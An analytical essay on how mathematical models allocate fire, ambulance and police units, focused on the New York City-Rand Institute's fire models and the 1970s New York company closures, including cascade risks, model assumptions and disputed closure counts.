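# Cascade risks when algorithms allocate fire, ambulance and police services

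## How emergency services are allocated and how harm can spread

Allocating emergency services means deciding how many fire companies, ambulances and police cars a city runs, where they wait, and which of them goes to a given call. Analysts have used mathematical models to help with these decisions since the late 1960s, and some cities now use machine learning for part of the work. Most allocation mistakes delay help to a few people by a few minutes. The more serious risk is a cascade, in which a cut in service causes damage, the damage creates more calls or keeps crews busy for longer, and further damage follows, perhaps in districts that the original plan did not change.

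A unit is the smallest crew and vehicle that a dispatcher can send to a call, such as an ambulance or a patrol car with its crew. In the fire service, a unit is called a company. A company staffs either an engine, whose crew put water on the fire, or a ladder truck, whose crew force doors, rescue people and break windows to let hot gases out.

### Siting, dispatch and relocation in one small city

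In 1990, New Haven, Connecticut, had about 130,000 people and budget problems. Its chief administrator asked two consultants whether the city could do without one of its fire companies. *Improving Fire Department Productivity* (Swersey, Goldring and Geyer, 1993), which the consultants later wrote with the fire chief, lists ten engine companies, five truck companies, a tactical unit for car wrecks and chemical spills, and four two-person medical units. Staffing each fire company cost about $750,000 a year.

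The consultants' question was about siting, the long-term choice of how many stations or units to keep and where to put them. Siting decisions are slow and political. Truck 5 looked like the obvious unit to cut to save money because it answered only 223 alarms in 1990, but without it the nearest truck would have taken about two minutes longer to reach the surrounding area. The city had proposed cutting it in the late 1970s but gave up when firefighters and residents objected.

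Dispatch is the choice of which unit or units to send to a call, and it takes seconds. Sending the nearest free unit can leave the next caller waiting longer if no other unit is free for miles. In *The Deployment of Emergency Services*, a guide to the New York City-Rand Institute's models, Walker (1975) lists the dispatcher's problems: how many vehicles to send, which ones, and whether a call should wait until the closest one comes free.

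Relocation means temporarily moving idle units to fill gaps left by busy ones. If a warehouse fire drew four engines to the east side of New Haven, a chief could move a western engine into one of the empty firehouses until those engines returned. Ambulances are easier to relocate because they can wait almost anywhere. *Recent Advances in Emergency Medical Services Management* (2015) notes that managers can change an ambulance's standby site during the day at little cost.

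All three services face these decisions, so Chaiken and Larson (1972), in *Methods for Allocating Urban Emergency Units*, could survey them together, adding only the planning of preventive patrols for the police. Computers are also appealing because there are so many possible plans. De Santis, Iannazzo and colleagues (2026), in *A Realistic Discrete Event Simulation model for Ambulance Location and Deployment*, give the number of ways to spread *n* identical ambulances over *m* bases as "*n* + *m* − 1 choose *n*". That is 715 arrangements for four ambulances and ten bases, and about 69 billion for twenty of each.

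A model picks one arrangement out of billions by minimizing or maximizing a quantity called the objective. Walker gives two objectives that a fire chief might reasonably want: the same average travel time in every region, or the lowest average travel time across all fires in the city. Minimizing the citywide average tends to put fire companies where fires are frequent and leave the quiet outskirts with longer waits, so the two objectives generally produce different arrangements.

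Two further measures describe how well a plan works once calls start to arrive. Availability is the share of time a unit is free to take a new call. New Haven's busiest company, Engine 6, went out 1,286 times in 1990 and spent 397 hours at incidents, so it was busy for 4.5% of the year and available for the rest. Coverage is the share of demand within a set travel time of either a station or a free unit. The choice between the two matters because a map based on stations can show full coverage even when half the engines are out.

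### Fires, patients and patrols

Fires can grow while crews are on their way. The housing ministry's annual statistics for England, MHCLG's *Detailed analysis of fires and response times to fires* (2026), classify home fires by how far they spread. In the year to March 2026, 29% did no fire damage, 34% burned only the item that first caught light, 22% stayed in the room of origin and 14% went further. So most fires are small whatever the brigade does, and a delay matters most for the minority that are about to spread beyond the room. The ministry's largest category is the whole building, so it does not distinguish fires that also spread to the house next door. Serious fires also need several crews at once, but official response times cover only the first vehicle, as the firefighters' union complains in FBU's *Static response times highlight need national standards*.

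An ambulance crew's job does not end at the scene. They may have to take the patient to hospital, and if the emergency department has no bed or no staff to take over, they stay with the patient, sometimes for hours. None of this counts towards the response time for that patient. It does decide whether an ambulance is free for the next one, and yet De Santis and colleagues cite a review in which 47% of modelling studies left out the time spent at the hospital. That is a large omission. AACE's *National Ambulance Data Full Data to March 2026* (2026), from England's association of ambulance chief executives, puts the hours lost to handover delays at over a tenth of face-to-face ambulance deployments that month. In June a heatwave pushed attendance at emergency departments to a record of more than 81,000 a day, and handover delays rose too, according to AACE's *National Ambulance Data Full Data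 to June 2026* (2026). An ambulance planner can therefore lose units to a shortage in a building that somebody else runs. (New Haven's medical units escaped this problem because private ambulances did the transport. They were busy only about 15% of the time.)

Police cars also differ in that they move about while they wait, and their crews come across incidents that nobody has phoned in, which Walker calls "pick-up jobs". Adding cars to a district therefore tends to increase the number of incidents recorded there, even if nothing else changes. If planners then send next year's cars to the districts with the most recorded incidents, they are relying on data that partly reflect where they sent cars before. This is a feedback loop, in which the result of one allocation changes the demand or the data used for the next. House fires and cardiac arrests are less prone to it, because somebody usually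 calls whether or not a crew is nearby.

### Why response time became the usual measure

Response time runs from the receipt of a call to the arrival of the first unit, and travel time is the part spent on the road. For the more serious class of fires in England, the average response time in the year to March 2026 was 9 minutes 25 seconds, of which 6 minutes 25 seconds was driving. Changing where units are based can do little to shorten the rest. Walker says more generally that deployment changes usually affect only travel time.

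Cities want short response times because they want fewer deaths, injuries and burned homes. Swersey and colleagues would have liked to relate those losses directly to the number and location of fire companies, but earlier attempts to work out how much a minute's difference in response time matters had produced nothing valid enough to apply from one city to another, so they used travel time instead. Travel time is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the outcome that matters. *Improving Emergency Responsiveness with Management Science* (Green and Kolesar, 2004) uses the same term for response time in New York, where Kolesar had worked on the fire models.

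There is a good statistical reason to judge fire services by travel time rather than deaths. New Haven had 262 building fires in 1990, and the consultants classed about a tenth of building fires as serious, which implies about 26 serious fires a year. If closing an engine company raised the death rate by a fifth, the city could still be unable to distinguish the increase from chance after a decade. Travel time can be measured for every call on the day it happens.

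*Time heals all wounds* (Blanchard, Coster and Pap, 2025) traces the familiar eight-minute ambulance standard to research on cardiac arrest that measured the time from the call to a critical treatment. Services then measured the time to the first unit's arrival instead, because that was easier to record, and extended the standard to every high-priority call. Response times are still the dominant measure. England's national targets are seven minutes for life-threatening cases and 18 minutes for other emergencies, though the health service has temporarily relaxed the 18-minute target to 30 (NHS Providers, 2026).

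The profession has begun to object to relying on response times to measure performance. *Joint Position Statement on EMS Performance Measures Beyond Response Times* (Kupas, Zavadsky and colleagues, 2024) won the support of bodies including the American College of Emergency Physicians. Kupas explained in Fire Engineering's *16 EMS Groups Publish Joint Statement on EMS Performance Metrics* that response times "have not generally been associated with improved patient outcomes". Blanchard and colleagues accept that minutes do matter in cardiac arrest, stroke and major trauma. But most calls are much less urgent, and an average over all of them can hide what happens to the few patients for whom speed is decisive.

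Critics of the New York fire models similarly wanted planners to judge a plan by recorded deaths, injuries, damage and workload instead of calculated travel times. Their case appears in UFOA's *Fire Department Performance Management*, on the website of the city's fire officers' union. Recent English figures show that response times and outcomes can be only loosely connected. The average response to a serious fire was 6 minutes 11 seconds in 1994–95, by the FBU's account, and is now more than three minutes longer. Yet fire deaths fell by 17% in the ten years to March 2026, and so did the number of home fires. I would not conclude that slower engines are harmless, since deaths might have fallen further with faster ones. The Christian Regenhard Center (2019), a research centre on emergency response in New York, lists housing type, poverty, household make-up and vacant buildings among the factors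 associated with fire losses, and travel times measure none of them.

### What closing one station could do

The consultants picked Engine 9 as the fire company New Haven could close with the least risk. The city chose to reorganize its crews instead, so the closure is a hypothetical example that uses real figures.

The direct harm is that engines arrive later. The first engine's average travel time across the city would have risen from 2.01 minutes by less than five seconds. Swersey and colleagues rightly call that figure misleading, because the whole increase falls on the streets around the closed station. There, the first engine would have arrived about 45 seconds later at roughly two serious fires a year, and the second engine would have been delayed about as long at roughly eight, a risk they judged small.

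Delayed harm takes years to appear, so a review twelve months after the closure would miss it. Suppose one of those fires destroys the top floor of a house, when a crew arriving earlier would have confined it to the kitchen. The tenants leave, the owner does not rebuild, and the house stands empty. The Christian Regenhard Center reports a strong correlation between vacancy and fires, so the empty house may well burn again. The correlation alone does not show which comes first, since fires empty buildings and poverty contributes to both.

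Spillover is an effect on places other than the one whose service changed. New Haven's Engine 9 answered 838 alarms in 1990 and worked 264 hours. With it gone, neighbouring companies do that work, and while they are out, their own districts depend on companies farther away. This would hardly have mattered in New Haven, because even if Engine 6 had taken on all 264 hours, it would have been busy only 7.5% of the time. The consultants could therefore safely use a model that assumes every company is always available. Walker considers that assumption reasonable as long as the average company is available at least 90% of the time. In a city where engines are out for a third of the night, the same model would still show no loss from busy neighbours, because it assumes that no company is ever busy.

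A cascade is a series of harms in which each makes the next more likely, so that the total far exceeds the first loss of service. Delays in reaching fires can cause one. When crews arrive late, the fire is bigger and occupies more companies for longer, which makes the next arrival even later. Such a cascade builds within hours and usually ends when there are fewer calls. A model can easily miss it, as Walker's guide shows. In the institute's police simulation, the length of a job did not depend on how quickly a car arrived. The modellers suspected that it might in reality, but nobody knew by how much.

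A cascade can also spread through buildings over years. It does so by contagion, in which a damaged building or area makes damage to its neighbours more likely. Flames can spread directly from one building to the next. An empty house can also attract arson, or lead the owner next door to stop paying for repairs. More empty houses mean more fires, which keep crews busier and can set off the faster cascade among them.

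### The threshold

Contagion can keep growing only if each case leads, on average, to more than one other. If each patient with an infection passes it to an average of 0.8 others, 100 cases lead to 80, then 64, and the outbreak dies out after about 500 cases in all. At 0.9, it still dies out, but only after about 1,000. Above the threshold of one, each round is larger than the last until the outbreak runs short of people to infect or something else changes.

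The same reasoning applies to abandoned buildings as to patients. Each abandoned building can bring down others, and better fire service reduces how many. Below a threshold level of service, damage grows by itself instead of dying out. A city well above that threshold can close a station and suffer little beyond the direct harm. The same closure could cause several times the damage in a city close to the threshold, even with the same few seconds added to its average response time, so the average would not distinguish the two cities.

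It is easy to fit this theory to almost any declining neighbourhood. New York is the case that people argue about. Green and Kolesar record that by 1978 the city had closed 24 fire company locations and disbanded ten of the companies. Has a cut in emergency services ever set off a cascade, there or anywhere else? If one can happen, how would a city detect the risk in time to reverse the cut?

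## The models built for New York's fire department, 1968–1975

Between 1963 and 1968, fire alarms in New York City rose from 116,000 a year to 227,000, while the fire department's resources hardly changed. By Green and Kolesar's account, some companies went out more than 8,000 times a year, or nearly once an hour. That is about six times as often as New Haven's busiest engine company in 1990.

John Lindsay had become mayor on a promise of reform, and his budget director, Frederick Hayes, wanted analysts to work on the city's problems. Hayes first asked the Ford Foundation to pay for a research institute. When that failed, he went to RAND, a think tank that had grown out of operations research for the US Air Force and was looking for civilian work. The fire project began in January 1968 and ended when the New York City-Rand Institute closed in September 1975. It cost about $500,000 a year,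 less than the city spent on a single fire company.

The project began with communications, because dispatchers still relied on a telegraph bell system from the days of horse-drawn engines. The analysts soon persuaded the department that it also needed to study how many fire companies to have and where to put them. They went to fires, slept in firehouses and spent months cleaning up five years of alarm records on punch cards that nobody had analysed. The firefighters' union resisted the timing of fire engines, and a few stopwatches were thrown against firehouse walls.

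### Simulating a busy night

The team's first large model was a simulation, a program that follows each alarm from the first report until the crews are back in quarters. The user supplies a list of alarms, with the location of each, the number of companies it needs and how long they will work there. The user can then change a rule, such as how many engines to send, and run the same alarms again to compare response times and workloads. Testing such changes in the real city would have been dangerous. A simulation was also the only practical way to model many fires at once. *An Approach to Solving Municipal Emergency Service Deployment Problems* (Walker, 1974) reports that Brooklyn sometimes had 20 or 25 alarms in progress on a summer evening. In Yonkers, just north of the city, even two alarms overlapped less than 2% of the time.

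When a street alarm box sounded, New York's traditional rule was to send the three nearest engines and the two nearest ladder trucks. If some of these were busy, the rest went, as long as there was at least one of each. *Using Simulation to Develop and Validate Analytic Models* (Ignall, Kolesar and Walker, 1978) found that the chance of both ladder trucks going was roughly the square of the fraction of time a ladder truck was free. In a simulated south Bronx where ladder trucks were free 62% of the time, only 34% of these alarms got two trucks at first. With trucks free 95% of the time, the share was 78% in one run and 87% in another. The first truck's response time does not measure this shortfall.

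The department's remedy was adaptive response, which sent fewer companies at first to alarms that were probably not serious, so that more were free for serious ones. *Improving the Deployment of New York City Fire Companies* (Ignall, Kolesar, Swersey and colleagues, 1975) describes its introduction in high-fire areas in November 1972, when the city also disbanded six of its 375 companies and moved seven. The policy made sense only where crews were overworked. Yonkers adopted a similar policy to deal with a supposed false alarm problem, although it had fewer than five false alarms a day. Walker pointed out that the only benefit there was more time in the firehouse for crews.

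The team also wrote a program for relocating fire companies to cover gaps. Gaps large enough to require relocation arose ten times a day on average, according to *An Algorithm for the Dynamic Relocation of Fire Companies* (Kolesar and Walker, 1974), but the department's preplanned moves assumed only one fire at a time. A plan could call for a company that was already at another fire. The new program treated the choice of moves as an optimization problem, using only the companies that were free. It was running on the department's computers by 1975 and was still in use on September 11, 2001, when about half of the city's companies went to the World Trade Center. That day it helped the chiefs move several dozen other companies into the gaps.

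### The square root law

The simulation needed a lot of data and cost about $100 a run. Peter Kolesar, one of the analysts, wondered aloud whether there was a simple general law instead. Edward Blum, who led the project, answered at once that response distance must be inversely proportional to the square root of the number of companies, because distance scales with the square root of area.

The argument goes like this. Suppose *N* free companies are evenly spaced over a region of *A* square miles. Each one covers a patch of *A*/*N* square miles, and if the patch is square, its sides are √(*A*/*N*) miles long. The average trip from the firehouse to a fire somewhere in the patch is a fixed fraction, *k*, of that side, however large or small the patch is. So:

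mean distance = *k*√(*A*/*N*)

If the firehouse is in the middle of the patch and the streets run parallel to the patch's sides, the average trip is a quarter of a side in one direction and a quarter in the other, which makes *k* 0.5. If firehouses are scattered at random, *k* is about 0.63. Walker's guide gives about 0.55 for real fire companies. The law implies that halving the average distance takes four times as many companies, and that each extra company reduces it by less than the one before.

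Some companies are always out, so *N* has to be the number stationed in the region minus the number busy. The average number busy is the alarm rate multiplied by the company time each alarm takes. Thirty alarms an hour, each taking 20 minutes of company time, keep an average of ten companies busy.

*Square Root Laws for the Fire Engine Response Distances* (Kolesar and Blum, 1973) supported the law with theory, simulations and measurements. The simulation tests used seven runs of the Bronx, each with about 3,500 alarms. The runs varied from 12 to 31 ladder trucks and from five to 30 alarms an hour. A full field test would have required the department to take companies away from a real district, which Ignall and colleagues called "unthinkable".

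Under the law, distance varies with the number of free companies raised to the power −0.5. In a typical run, the fitted power was −0.501, using the number free at the moment of each alarm. Across the seven runs, using the average number of ladder trucks free over a whole run, it was −0.622. The team considered this close enough, but it means that halving the average number of free trucks lengthened trips by 54%, compared with 41% under the law. Some of this gap is expected, because trips lengthen more when trucks are scarce than they shorten when trucks are plentiful. A formula that uses only the average number free therefore understates the average distance, and the error grows in districts that alternate between quiet and overload. The tests also compared the formula with a simulation, which the team explicitly assumed was realistic.

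To estimate travel time from distance, the department timed over 2,000 real runs in the summer of 1971. *Determining the Relation between Fire Engine Travel Times and Travel Distances* (Kolesar, Walker and Hausner, 1975) reports that travel time grew with the square root of distance on short runs and in proportion to distance on long ones. With the typical values in Walker's guide, a trip of more than 0.38 miles takes 0.65 minutes plus 1.7 minutes per mile. ISO, which rates fire protection for insurers, still uses RAND's travel time equation, according to *Estimating the Travel Time of Fire Apparatus* from MTAS, a University of Tennessee advisory service.

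### Why a fast district can look like the place to cut

In an invented example with *k* set at 0.6, a city with two regions has to close one fire company. Region X is dense, with 16 companies in 4 square miles and 30 alarms an hour. Region Y is spread out, with four companies in 16 square miles and one alarm an hour.

| | Free companies, before and after | Mean distance, before and after (miles) | Added distance per call (miles) | Added distance for all calls in an hour (miles) |
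|---|---|---|---|---|
| X, every company free | 16, then 15 | 0.30, then 0.31 | 0.01 | 0.3 |
| X, ten companies busy | 6, then 5 | 0.49, then 0.54 | 0.05 | 1.4 |
| Y, every company free | 4, then 3 | 1.20, then 1.39 | 0.19 | 0.2 |

A planner who assumes that every company is free and looks at the added distance per call will close a company in X. Closing one there seems to add about one second of driving, compared with 19 seconds in Y. The choice also looks fair, because engines in X travel a quarter as far as those in Y.

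But X has so many companies because it has so many alarms. Closing a company does not reduce the work, so ten of the remaining 15 are still busy and only five are free, down from six. The added distance per call is nearly five times what the planner expected. X also has 30 times as many calls as Y, so its total added distance is more than seven times Y's.

Thirty to one is an extreme ratio, and many of the alarms in a district like X could be false. But with ten companies busy, closing a company in X adds more total distance than closing one in Y once X has about four times as many alarms. A planner who assumes that every company is free would put the break-even point at 19 times. At any ratio between four and 19, that assumption leads the planner to close the wrong company, even after counting every call.

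Averaging over the day can produce the same mistake. New York kept the same number of companies on duty around the clock, although alarms peaked in the evening. Suppose X has ten companies busy for six hours in the evening and two for the rest of the day. The daily average is four, for which the formula gives an added distance of 0.015 miles per call, a third of the true evening figure. The RAND team proposed several ways of matching crews to the hours when alarms came in, but the firefighters' union defeated them all.

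### Choosing regions, then firehouses

Whether X should lose a company also depends on the objective. Walker's 1974 paper divides ten companies between two regions of similar size, one with many fires and one with few. Total response time is lowest when the busier region gets eight companies and the quieter one gets two, while a five–five split makes response times equal. Walker thought people in the quieter region would not accept the eight–two split, and should not be "penalized for being careful and not having a lot of fires". That wording is doubtful, because old housing and poverty also cause fires. Walker did not favour the five–five split either, since it would leave crews idle in the quieter region while those in the busier one were overworked and slow to arrive.

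Kenneth Rider's Parametric Allocation Model let the city balance two objectives with a single number. According to *A Parametric Model for the Allocation of Fire Companies* (Rider, 1976), a setting of 0 equalizes average travel times between regions, and a setting of 1 minimizes the citywide average. The program first gives each region enough companies to handle its average workload, then divides the rest according to the setting.

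In the example, if Y's small workload is ignored, the program would first give X the ten companies that its alarms keep busy. With the setting at 0, it would split the other ten by area, two to X and eight to Y. X would fall from 16 companies to 12, and engines would travel an average of 0.85 miles in each region. Minimizing the average distance instead would leave X with 18 or 19 companies. The setting alone therefore determines whether X loses four companies or gains at least two, so allowing for busy companies is not enough to protect a busy district. Walker's guide records that the department used the model in December 1974 and June 1975 to decide which regions should lose companies.

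Once a city knew how many companies each region should have, it could test particular closures with the firehouse siting model. This program measures the distances between firehouses and alarm boxes from their map positions. It assigns each box to its nearest company and converts the distance into minutes. Then it averages the results for the whole city, for each region and for the boxes that a proposed change would affect, with separate figures for serious fires and the longest trips.

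The program calculates each travel time as if the nearest company were always in its firehouse, so a box gets the same time at 4 a.m. as on the busiest evening in July. Walker's guide recommended the simulation instead for large cities where the average company was busy more than 10% of the time. A company that made 8,000 runs a year of 20 minutes each would have been busy 30% of the time.

Even so, Green and Kolesar say the siting model played a central role in New York's later closure decisions. The institute had developed it with federal money and first applied it in cities such as Yonkers and Trenton, where static times were a fair approximation. In the busiest parts of New York, static times were outside the limits the institute had set. When Green and Kolesar visited the fire department's planners nearly 30 years later, the model was still in use, but it could no longer weight travel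 times by the number of incidents, and the staff were making rough corrections by hand.

### The police version

The institute also built a Patrol Car Allocation Model for the police. Calls to the police often have to wait for a free car, so this model estimates the wait as well as the travel time. A commander could use it to find how many cars a precinct needed so that fewer than 20% of calls had to wait. Ignall and colleagues compared its underlying formula with a detailed simulation, using real calls from a Brooklyn precinct in July and August 1972. Their results matched closely, including the point at which losing another car makes waits rise steeply.

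The formula assumed one car per call, although over 30% of calls in New York drew more than one. While there were plenty of cars, planners could correct for this by raising the call rate in the formula, and the correction passed a test on calls from 1972. After the city reduced the patrol force in the late 1970s, leaving fewer spare cars, the police found that the model seriously underestimated delays even with the correction.

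Other agencies also acquired the institute's models. Chaiken (1977), in *Implementation of Emergency Service Deployment Models in Operating Agencies*, found that more than half of the agencies that acquired a model used it. For five of the six models, nearly all users changed their operations as a result.

### From distance to damage

The analysts knew that travel time was a proxy for the loss of life and property. *A Simulation Model of Fire Department Operations* (Carter and Ignall, 1970) discusses using internal measures of performance as proxies for global ones, and treats deaths as important but rare events that need special handling. Nobody had a reliable estimate of how much more life or property would be lost with each extra minute of travel. The analysts could therefore use the models to rank plans by travel time, but not to judge whether the money saved by a closure was worth the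 harm.

RAND's *Fire Severity and Response Distance* gave a partial answer in 1977, two years after the institute had closed. It used records of 115,000 building fires in New York from 1968 to 1970 and counted a fire as serious if it destroyed more than 15% of the building's contents. The study estimated that 3% to 7% of fires were already serious when the dispatcher sent the first company. The share that were serious on arrival rose with response distance in nine of the ten cases examined. In wood-frame and other non-fireproof buildings, it typically rose by about 5% for each extra mile.

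That 5% is presumably a proportional increase, for example from 5% of fires to 5.25%. The study's other comparisons must be proportional, since it describes shares of 3% to 7% as differing by 10%. On that reading, the closure in X with ten companies busy would cause about one extra serious fire in every 8,500 fires, and the closure in Y about one in every 2,150. X would still have more extra serious fires in total than Y if it had 30 times as many building fires. If the 5% means five percentage points, the effect of the closures would be about 20 times as large.

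This is fairly good evidence that a few hundred extra feet of driving did not, by themselves, turn many small fires into large ones. It is weaker evidence that closures were safe, because the study compared fires only by their distance from the first company to arrive and did not measure the effect of a second ladder truck being busy elsewhere. The study also measured damage within a building, so it left out fires that spread next door and tenants who never moved back.

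### What the models held fixed

The models assumed that the number of fires did not depend on what the city did with its fire companies. The simulation took its alarms from past records or a random generator, and a late arrival did not add any. According to Walker's guide, another of the simulation's main assumptions was that a delay in getting enough companies to a fire does not lengthen the work there. The square root law takes the alarm rate and the working time per alarm as inputs. *A Model for Predicting Average Fire Engine Travel Times* (Kolesar, 1975), which helped New York decide on changes to its companies, treats both as constants and multiplies them to get the number of busy companies.

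These assumptions leave out both kinds of cascade. The working time per alarm goes up if late crews face bigger fires, and the alarm rate goes up if burned-out buildings attract more fires. Either way more companies are busy, which has a large effect in a district like X. If the companies' work rises 10% after the closure in X, only four of the 15 are free and the mean distance is 0.60 miles. That is 0.11 miles more than before the closure, more than twice the increase the formula predicts with the work held constant. If the work rises 20%, the increase in distance is 0.20 miles, over four times the prediction. The formula soon becomes unreliable beyond that, since Walker recommends it only where more than two companies are free on average.

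If the 1977 estimate is right, a closure could not increase the work by that much through distance alone, because 0.05 miles would raise the number of serious fires by about a quarter of 1%. A cascade in X would need a stronger link, such as crews fighting fires without enough help or landlords abandoning damaged buildings. Deborah and Rodrick Wallace, the models' best-known critics, later argued that New York had such a link.

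The analysts allowed for changes in the alarm rate. For long-range planning in New York, they graphed response distance under several projected alarm rates. In Denver, they used the simulation to test a plan to cut companies from 44 to 39, and found no significant deterioration even at twice the peak alarm rate. The same test would have shown the danger in X, where doubling the alarms would require 20 companies and only 15 would be left. But in all this work, the analysts entered the higher alarm rate as a forecast, which stayed the same whether or not the city closed a firehouse.

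## What New York closed and what followed, 1972–1978

New York added fire companies before it began to remove them. In 1968, after a workload dispute with the fire unions went to arbitration, the city opened 16 companies in poor neighbourhoods, according to *Benign Neglect and Planned Shrinkage* (Wallace and Wallace, 2017), an excerpt from the critics' book on the fires. *History of FDNY Units* (2018), a list on the fire officers' union website, shows only ten new engine and ladder companies that year, or 16 including chiefs' units. Most of the ten were second sections, each a second crew and vehicle housed with an overloaded company. By 1971 the city had added five more companies and six part-time units for the busiest hours.

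The extra companies did not always bring the relief the department expected. Engine 85 joined Engine 82 in the South Bronx in July 1967, and in 1968 they were the two busiest engines in the city. Because of the three-engine rule, Engine 85 often responded as an unneeded second or third engine. Charles Kirby, the chief in charge of the South Bronx, still thought the additions worthwhile. In 1970 he wrote that they would absorb much of the expected rise in fires but not remove its causes.

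### The cuts, round by round

Fire Commissioner Robert Lowery announced the first large package of closures and moves on November 8, 1972. The city would disband six engine companies and move seven other engine companies and squads, under a programme meant to eliminate 20 companies in all. *Maye v. Lindsay* (1972), a federal court opinion on the package, records that two of the six and five of the seven were in "ghetto areas". Wallace and Wallace write that the affected companies served poor, overcrowded neighbourhoods, but the court's figures support that for only seven of the 13. Engine 2, on West 43rd Street in Manhattan, was one of the companies outside those areas. It closed on November 25, according to *Fire Company Locations of New York City* (Boucher, 2018).

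The effects of moving a company varied widely. One Bronx second section became Ladder 58 at the same address. Another moved from a busy part of the Bronx to Throgs Neck, on the borough's quiet eastern edge, and Engine 208 moved from Brooklyn to Staten Island. For people near the old firehouses, those last two moves had the same effect as closures.

The next large round of closings came in late 1974 under Mayor Abraham Beame. Beame announced 12, but John O'Hagan, who had been chief of the department since 1964 and commissioner since October 1973, persuaded him to accept eight. O'Hagan found other savings in fireboats and support units. This account comes from *"The Fires..." by Joe Flood*, a rebuttal of Flood's book by Wolfe, O'Hagan's daughter. Flood blames O'Hagan for the fires. Wolfe's rebuttal is partisan, but it draws on annual reports and court files.

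By mid-1975 the city could not pay its bills. On July 2 it laid off 1,600 firefighters and closed 21 fire companies by Wolfe's count, or 26 by Flood's. Fourteen reopened two days later when state money arrived, and Wolfe reports that the other seven reopened within about two weeks. In November the city closed seven more, none of them in the Bronx. Wallace and Wallace also list a round of closings in 1976.

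Smaller crews and a smaller first response may have mattered as much as the closings. In 1975 the department cut engine crews from five firefighters to four and ladder crews from six to five (Thomson, 2012). Between late 1974 and the end of 1975, it also dropped the third engine from its standard response, leaving two engines and two ladder trucks. By those figures, a full first response fell from 27 firefighters to 18, even near firehouses that stayed open. The reduction was probably smaller in the busiest districts, because many alarms there had never received a full response.

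The city was also installing street alarm boxes that let a dispatcher speak to the caller. If nobody answered, the dispatcher sent one engine. Under a later policy, the dispatcher sent none at peak times. Flood describes a fatal fire in East Harlem where a child who could not hear or speak used one of these boxes and no crew came.

### Why the counts disagree

In *A Synergism of Plagues*, Wallace (1988) gives the largest of the published totals for the cuts.

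| Source | Period | What the count covers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green and Kolesar | To 1978 | Locations closed, and companies permanently disbanded | 24 and 10 |
| Thomson | 1972–75 | Companies cut | 35 |
| Wallace | 1972–76 | Units disbanded, or moved away from crowded areas with many fires | About 50 |
| Wolfe | 1965–77 | Engine and ladder companies disbanded, and opened | 28 and 23 |

Green and Kolesar's two figures differ because a company could leave its firehouse and keep operating elsewhere. Thomson's figure of 35 comes from the Wallaces' work. The city had about 375 companies, so 35 is close to the tenth that the Wallaces say it closed or moved. Thomson places 27 of the 35 in the areas with the greatest need for protection. Wallace's figure of 50 refers to "firefighting units", which may include squads and part-time units. Wolfe counts those separately and reports that the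 city disbanded 45 special units of all kinds and opened 25.

The sources can disagree even about individual units. Wolfe counts the second sections of Engines 41 and 50 as closed in 1974, but *History of FDNY Units* records that they became Engine 66 and Ladder 61.

The relevant measure for the fires is how much help remained near them, compared with 1971. Green and Kolesar's count of ten is too low for that purpose because it omits Engine 208, which moved to Staten Island but was not disbanded. Wolfe's net loss of five companies is lower still because it subtracts openings from 1965 onwards from the later cuts. Her borough figures also add up to 21 openings, not 23. Wallace's 50 is too high if it includes units that were renamed but did not move. Thomson's 27 is probably the closest to a useful count, though if the list includes both half-mile moves and closures, it counts them the same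 way.

### Who chose the companies

The budget determined how much the fire department had to cut. Green and Kolesar say that by 1974 the mayor's office was explicitly asking for more closings, and that the department used the models to find the ones likely to do the least harm. The New York City-Rand Institute was a contractor and had shut by the time of the November 1975 closings, although Wallace writes that it had "overall management of the fire department".

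By the Wallaces' own account, the fire department relied on a regional model for the 1972 and 1974 rounds of closures. The model compared areas with similar fire hazards and selected those with the fastest calculated responses to lose companies. Someone in the department still had to choose which firehouse in each area would lose its company. The department did not use the firehouse siting model to compare particular closures until 1975.

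The regional model allowed for busy companies. Homer Bishop, the chief who worked with the analysts, testified in 1974 that the department had weighted response distances by availability. But the Wallaces report that the analysts assumed each alarm took two engines when the standard was three. If every alarm had drawn three, 50 percent more engines would have been busy than the model allowed for. The error would have been largest in the districts with the most alarms and would have made closings there look safer than they were.

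The journalist Joe Flood gave the best-known account of the decisions in *The Fires* (2010). According to the summary in New Politics' *The Fires Next Time*, Flood portrays O'Hagan as a brilliant reformer who used RAND's analysis to justify closings that two mayors needed. Wolfe objects that Flood cites no internal memo showing how O'Hagan chose. She adds that as chief he answered to the commissioner, not to Mayor Lindsay, and that no agency could refuse the mayor's budget office. Her points are a fair defence of O'Hagan on the size of the cuts, but they do less to explain the choice of companies, since she also says that the chief was responsible for every aspect of operations.

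Flood also claims that O'Hagan used closures to punish the union. Wolfe denies this but acknowledges that after the 1973 strike, the department disbanded the company of the union's president, Richard Vizzini, as part of a transfer of 150 firefighters. The department therefore closed at least one company for a reason unrelated to response times.

Chiefs could also overrule a list. A passage from Flood in *Why the Bronx Burned in the 1970s* describes the department listing possible closings from among the companies with the fewest runs and the smallest effect on predicted response time. In this account, senior chiefs and borough commanders then removed any that mattered for reasons not in the data, such as a nearby hospital or gas tanks, and substituted others. Whether or not the department worked this way in the early 1970s, it cannot have chosen its 1974 closings by low run counts, because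 the second sections it closed that year included some that had been among the city's 25 busiest companies in 1969.

A more serious charge, which Segregation by Design's *The Bronx* repeats from Flood, is that officials stepped in to save stations in richer areas that had been recommended for closing. Green and Kolesar, who have no reason to exaggerate the point, concede that some of the considerations were "overtly political". Wolfe replies that Flood names no example, and that Engine 267 in Queens closed on schedule despite a protest from the local assemblyman. The Wallaces make a narrower claim, that the companies that reopened had closed after 1974, mostly in racially mixed areas that were starting to gentrify. Politics clearly played some part, but the evidence that rich districts were systematically spared is thin without a list of the models' recommendations to compare with the actual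 closings.

Opponents challenged both rounds of cuts in federal court, arguing that they discriminated by race. Both judges refused to stop the closings while the cases went on. Judge Stewart ruled on November 22, 1972, the date the city had set for the first round of changes. Judge Cannella (1974) ruled on the second round in *Towns v. Beame*, the day before eight companies were due to close. The city's analysis did help defeat the suits, as Green and Kolesar say, but neither case reached a final ruling on discrimination. The plaintiffs let the cases lapse, and they ended by agreement in 1974 and 1976.

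### Where planned shrinkage fits

Roger Starr, the city's housing administrator, publicly proposed "planned shrinkage" in 1976. He wanted to hasten the population decline already under way in the worst-hit neighbourhoods, so that the city could concentrate further service cuts in a few places instead of thinning services everywhere. The city had already made the cuts of 1972, 1974 and 1975, so his proposal cannot have caused them.

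The Wallaces argue that the policy existed long before it had official backing. They trace it to a book Starr published in 1966, but the passages they quote are about moving people for urban renewal and do not mention withdrawing fire companies. They also cite the city's 1969 master plan, which predicted that two-thirds to three-quarters of the homes in the South Bronx district would be vacated within five years and called for the land to be used for industry, and a 1970 memo to President Nixon in which his adviser Daniel Patrick Moynihan used the institute's fire data and recommended "benign neglect" on the issue of race. These documents show that some officials expected, and even welcomed, the clearance of poor districts, but none contains an order to close a firehouse to bring it about.

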